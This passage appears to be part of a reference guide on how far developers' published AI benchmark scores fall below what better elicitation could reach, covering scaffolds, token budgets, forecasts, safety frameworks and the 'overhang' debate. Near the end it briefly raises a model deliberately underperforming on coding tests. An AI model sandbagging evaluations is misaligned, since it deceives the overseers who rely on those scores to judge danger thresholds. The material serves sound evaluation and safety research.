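- **The model.** The public o3 was tuned for chat and had smaller compute settings than the version OpenAI tested in December, according to Dataconomy. ARC Prize also found that the released model did significantly worse than the preview on its puzzles, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports.
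- **The setup.** OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the group suggests that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold.
- **The problems.** Epoch AI thinks the two organisations may have used different sets of FrontierMath problems.

OpenAI's own announcement gives a better idea of how much the setup mattered. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, noted that OpenAI announced two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The lower score for o3 agrees with Epoch AI's result. If both scores came from the same version of o3, extra computation and other elicitation added at least 15 points. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance.

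The table adds three more cases. OpenAI's figure for o3-mini comes from *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, and the Grok 4 scores come from the leaderboard comparisons described earlier. OpenAI's figure for Astra comes from its launch post. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI had raised that figure from 98.6% in a draft.

| Model and test | Developer's score | Outside score | Known or likely differences |
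|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% | Model version and compute; perhaps scaffold and problems |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 32% | 11% | Perhaps compute, scaffold and problems |
| Grok 4, SWE-bench Verified | 72–75% | 58.6% | Scaffold |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.99% | 99.9% | Few: ARC Prize used the memory features OpenAI designed |

The FrontierMath scores are less exact than they look, because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

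Similar gaps appear on coding tests when outsiders use a standard scaffold, as in the earlier results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro and GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scaffolds built by outsiders have also raised scores on Terminal-Bench, but those gains are weak evidence that outsiders can get more from a model than its developer, since some may come from tuning on the test.

Scores agree much better on simple tests. Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond matched those from independent runs.

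An outsider's low score can also come from a technical fault. When Epoch AI ran open models through various hosting companies, some of the companies returned errors or cut answers short. One ignored the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Newer models, which outsiders most want to test quickly, had more of these problems. Limited staff time can also lower scores. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study, and less on the others.

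### A forecast with low and high elicitation

Most forecasts of AI capability don't account for how hard testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, but *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Its simple scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, Python and a file editor, with up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and the model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold with the same model solved 62.2%, 29 points more. Both scores came from outsiders, so the gap is between two levels of outside effort, not between outsiders and Anthropic.

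They used release dates to predict how highly users would rate future models in a public chatbot comparison, then used those predicted ratings to predict test scores. The low forecast used only results from the simple scaffold, while the high forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards.

| Forecast | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
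| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (professional-level hacking exercises), January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too low. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025, five months before the forecast date. OpenAI's scaffold seems to have been simple too, with a command line and a tool for editing files. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems, but GPT-5 would still have scored above 71% if it had failed all of them.

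The high forecast may have been somewhat too high. In the survey of agent design mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored at most 77.6%, though a better scaffold might have raised that. If these figures are typical, the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds had shrunk well below the 33 points in the forecast. Training probably explains much of the narrowing. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning training became common, and warned that such training could make their forecasts too cautious.

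Progress on Cybench was faster than forecast. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score in April 2026, about eight months before even the high forecast. That month was the start of the forecast's 95% range, which ran to April 2029.

### Are dangerous abilities further below their best?

The cases give some support to the idea that developers publish scores close to the best a model can achieve on headline abilities, but further below its best on dangerous ones. In mathematics and coding, outsiders usually matched or fell short of the developer's launch score. Their largest gains over published scores were in hacking.

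Incentives could produce this pattern. A high coding score attracts customers, so a developer has good reason to choose the best scaffold and settings. In a safety test, it may only need to show that a model falls below a threshold, and a higher score could oblige it to add expensive safeguards. But the evidence that developers try less hard on hacking tests is weak. Palisade's best comparison used the benchmark creators' scaffold as its baseline, and XBOW never measured GPT-5 outside its own product.

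There are exceptions in both directions. OpenAI tried hard to make gpt-oss better at hacking but barely raised its score, so the ordinary score was already close to the best OpenAI could get. In mathematics, Huang and Yang got much better Olympiad results from Gemini 2.5 Pro than MathArena had. Developers are also starting to promote their models' hacking ability. Anthropic made it central to the announcement of Mythos, which gave the company a reason to show the model at its best.

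Much of the apparent difference may come from the tests. Hacking exercises take many steps and have an exact check for success, so better tools and repeated attempts raise scores. A multiple-choice biology test has neither feature. We therefore can't use the larger gains in hacking to estimate how far developers understate other dangerous abilities.

### Which results get published

People are more likely to publish a result when they beat an existing score. Suppose 20 teams each try a new scaffold that makes no real difference, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of the 20 will beat the true score by 5 to 6 points. If only that team publishes, readers will see a gain that doesn't exist. Chance on this scale can't explain GPT-4o's 62-point rise on InterCode-CTF, but it could explain many of the smaller gains that vendors announce.

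An outside test makes news when its score is far below the developer's, as happened with o3, but attracts little attention when it confirms the developer's score. Published cases therefore probably exaggerate how often outside tests and developers' scores disagree.

Competitions and regular testing programmes are less selective. Palisade's leaderboards include its own poor results, and AISI and Epoch AI test most major models whether or not the scores are surprising. But people still choose whether to enter a competition. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted. Another company that builds them asked to join, and its agent finished first among the AI entries in both competitions.

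## How large a gap should a reader of developers' scores assume?

When a developer reports a headline score from its own scaffold with a generous token budget, a reader should usually assume that further elicitation would add 0 to 5 percentage points. If the test allowed few tokens or used an interface that discarded the model's earlier work, the reader should assume a gain of at least 10 points, and the gain can exceed 50. To choose between these estimates, the reader has to work out which enhancements the developer has already used.

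### Five questions to ask, in order

1. What scaffold, tools, token budget and number of attempts did the developer use? Only the missing enhancements can add anything. The most serious fault to look for is a scaffold that loses the history of a long task, followed by a small token budget.
2. Can a machine check the answer? If so, pass@k is a realistic target. If not, extra attempts soon stop helping.
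3. How close is the score to the ceiling, which faulty questions can put below 100%?
4. Can anyone fine-tune the weights? If so, the reader should allow a lot for tasks the model refused and little for tasks the developer trained it to do.
5. How long will the model stay in use? A company that replaces its model every few months can ignore techniques that nobody has invented yet. Anyone assessing open weights has to repeat the estimate as methods improve.

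In its example protocol, METR (2024) suggests a token budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task. If an expert costs $100 an hour, a one-hour task needs a budget of at least $200. AISI's hacking attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so even budgets that testers consider large can fall far below METR's suggested level.

### Why separate gains don't add up

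Two enhancements often fix some of the same failures. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks. A better scaffold alone would fix 10 of those failures, and five attempts at each task, without the scaffold, would fix 12. If 7 of the failures are common to both, the two enhancements together would fix 15, not 22.

Other combinations of enhancements raise a score by more than the sum of their separate gains. For example, a hundred attempts or a verifier adds little alone, but using both can add tens of points.

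The gain also depends on the model and on the enhancements it already has. Zhang and colleagues point out that a scaffold that makes a model check its work helps an overconfident model more than a cautious one. They also list an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developer cut its tools from 15 to two, so adding tools to a good setup can make it worse.

Multiplying the effects of the separate parts of a setup is also unreliable. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine parts that each preserve a fixed share of a model's ability. If each preserves 95%, the product is 63%, and if each preserves 90%, it is 39%, so the result depends heavily on the assumed share. The paper warns that the parts interact and can compensate for one another, and that some of its example figures also include a change of model.

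A safer approach is to count the largest missing enhancement in full and let the others raise only the upper end of the range.

### Four worked examples

The ranges below are this reference's judgement of what a capable team could achieve within a few months without a new large training run. They are based on the experiments in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them on new models.

| Reported result | Allowance | Best score the model could plausibly reach |
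|---|---|---|
| 94% on a multiple-choice science exam | 0 to 3 points | 94% to 97% |
| 75% on a coding benchmark, in the developer's own scaffold | 0 to 5 points | 75% to 80% |
| 40% on hacking exercises, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt | 10 to 35 points | 50% to 75% |
| 30% on unfamiliar games, through a minimal interface | 20 to 65 points | 50% to 95% |

On the exam, the model reasons before it answers and has no tools, and about 3% of the questions are faulty. Special prompts rarely help reasoning models, and web search added almost nothing on GPQA, a similar test. But a gain of 3 points would halve the model's errors, which could matter a lot to someone who relies on its answers. The allowance is small partly because the model's score is already near the maximum, so it doesn't imply a small gap on harder questions.

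On the coding benchmark, the developer counted one attempt per task and allowed plenty of tokens. In the larger controlled comparisons, switching between well-built scaffolds usually changed the score by less than 5 points. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a search subagent raised the score on SWE-bench Pro by about 2 points. Automated tuning raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 7 points, which exceeds that 5-point range, but some of the gain may come from overfitting. If the user has reliable tests and can run several attempts, the upper end of the range rises to about 10 points.

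Someone who plans to use a different scaffold should also allow for a lower score, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 lost roughly 10 to 15 points outside their developers' scaffolds.

For the hacking exercises, the developer used a simple scaffold and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes between four and five doublings. AISI's results suggest 3 to 5 points per doubling, or 13 to 22 points in total. The range starts at 10 rather than 13 because agents often stop before using their full budget.

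An attacker can also retry until it finds the hidden flag, which proves success. Allowing ten attempts raised GPT-4o's score on InterCode-CTF by 20 points. The upper end of 35 includes only 13 points for retries and a better scaffold combined, because a longer attempt would also solve many of the tasks that a retry would. If one failure locks the attacker out, the upper end falls to about 25. Open weights would not change the range much, since OpenAI's attempts to fine-tune gpt-oss for hacking added at most 4 points.

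In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the interface passes on only the model's brief notes from one move to the next. Better memory added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 36 for GPT-6 Astra. The upper end of the assumed gap also allows for saved files and the ability to run code. Claude Opus 5 scored above 95% with these, although on different games from its official 30%.

The quickest way to narrow this range is to rerun the test with the full history. If the interface already keeps the full history, a gap of 0 to 20 points is more reasonable. A model that starts near zero may gain very little, since memory and code can't make up for failing to understand the game.

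### How institutions set their allowance

METR's elicitation guidelines include part of the allowance for this gap in the score itself. A tester may count a run as a success if it failed only for a "spurious" reason, such as a bug or a refusal. If an agent solves 100 of 200 tasks and fails 12 more for such reasons, its score rises from 50% to 56%. The guidelines treat some failures as trade-offs, where an easy fix for one task could cause problems on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The tester can fix such failures during the test or try to train them away beforehand on separate tasks.

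The tester then states that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that the safety margin, if there is one, is large enough. METR suggests that another team later try to beat the score. It described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

METR's protocol adds a further adjustment for later elicitation before the tester compares the score with a danger threshold, but it doesn't fix the size. It sorts tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as the level below. Adding up the success rates at the seven levels gives L, and the time horizon in hours is:

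H = 4^L / 60

Suppose better elicitation raises the success rate by 8 points at every level, the same gain METR got from its own work on GPT-4. L then rises by 0.56, and the horizon becomes about 2.2 times as long. The real increase would be smaller if the model already solved nearly all the easy tasks.

The protocol's one fixed figure is a "very conservative" bound of one hour. If a model's measured horizon is below that, METR considers a catastrophe risk above 0.1% unlikely, even if the developer scales the model up fourfold. This bound is of little use for current leading models, which can complete much longer tasks. METR also calls its estimates of performance after further elicitation "very approximate".

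OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives no numerical margin in its rules for evaluations. OpenAI tries to match the effort of the attacker it is worried about. It uses the highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It treats the result as a lower bound on capability and says it takes the remaining uncertainty into account, but doesn't specify how.

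These rules may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising the framework after Astra came close to the "critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI described its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

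Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set numerical thresholds for when to test a model again. It required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which Anthropic judged from automated tests, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no better way to measure them. The two thresholds are roughly consistent with the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, whose central but very uncertain estimate of tenfold growth a year implies about 3.2-fold growth in six months.

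The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without "surprising advances" in widely available enhancements. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold.

Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, when it released a policy that GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as substantially updated. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers across the industry give strong arguments that their systems are safe, but sets no fixed elicitation margin. This lets Anthropic adapt to new methods but gives outsiders less to check.

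*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without such a limit, people outside a company can't tell whether its elicitation margin is large enough. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more in practice than its framework promises.

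Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, but they don't propose how many points to allow for elicitation.

### The dispute over an "AI overhang"

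Some people think these allowances are far too small because existing models have a lot of ability that nobody has learned to use, often called an "overhang". Users kept finding new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release. Companies now spend much more effort building the next model than studying the last one, so a lot may remain undiscovered. If so, a model could be well past a danger threshold by the time a test shows it has reached that threshold.

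Sceptics reply that developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out most of the capability that is easy to elicit. They doubt that commercial scaffolds would add much on standard coding tests, and the later experiments by METR and by Liu and Han largely support that view. Sceptics also argue that many failures come from weak reasoning, which a scaffold can't fix.

The two sides disagree most about tasks that are hard to check, such as running a business or using websites over many days. Developers have had less opportunity to train models on these tasks, so poor scores may reflect the setup more than the model. One proposed way to bound the gap is to assume a model could do as well on these tasks as on the coding tasks it was trained for. If it completes half of the programming tasks that take a person eight hours, the tester assumes it could complete half of the office tasks that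 take that long. But human working time may not measure difficulty equally well in both fields, and the bound fails if the model also deliberately underperforms on the coding tasks.

A more direct test is whether extra effort can bring an old model up to the level of a new one. On ARC-AGI-1, Greenblatt's sampling method raised GPT-4o's score by 38 points, about half the difference between GPT-4o and the o3 preview that followed six months later. That is a large gain, but few tests suit the method so well.

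The evidence favours the sceptics on standard coding tests and the other side on tests that restrict memory or tokens. The question is still open for messy tasks.

### Published papers often test old models

Readers of academic papers face a different gap, between the model tested and the best model publicly available at the time. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. Across the 12,668 it could score, the median gap was 10.45 ECI points. An earlier version of the audit, with 4,766 papers, put the median at 10.85.

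The 10-point ECI gap is between different models, so it is not an elicitation gap, and ECI points are not percentage points. Part of the gap comes from age, because researchers tested models that newer ones had already surpassed. Another part comes from choosing a smaller model, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available. Missing tools and weak prompts are a separate problem that the ECI comparison doesn't measure.

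At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, 10.45 points equals about nine months of progress at the frontier. But only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their tests, so most of the audit's dates are estimates. If those estimates are too late, the models look more outdated than they were when tested. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. These papers may also reflect more careful work than the rest.

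A reader who wants to know what current AI can do therefore has to adjust for both the newer models and the weak setup. Only the weak setup creates an elicitation gap, which is often impossible to estimate because only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on.

### What developers should report

Readers would have to guess much less if developers reported at least the following with each score:

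- The exact model version, the date of the test and the level of reasoning effort.
- The scaffold, its prompts and tools, and what it does with the model's earlier reasoning when the context window fills up.
- The limits on tokens, steps and time, the average cost per task, and the share of attempts that hit a limit.
- The number of attempts and how the developer chose the final answer, with a single-attempt score beside any pass@k.
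- The tasks used for tuning, any tasks left out, and the treatment of refusals and leaked answers.
- The number of repeat runs and the margin of error.

Frontier Lag proposes VERSIO-AI, a similar 13-item checklist for researchers. For comparisons between models, Zhang and colleagues recommend either running every model in one disclosed scaffold or testing each in several and reporting how much the results vary.

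Two extra runs would help even more. A run in a simple public scaffold would show how much of the score depends on the developer's own software. A run with a larger token budget would show whether the score is still rising. For example, if a model scores 40% with 2.5 million tokens and 47% with 10 million, it gains 3.5 points per doubling. If that rate continues, it would score about 55% with 50 million.
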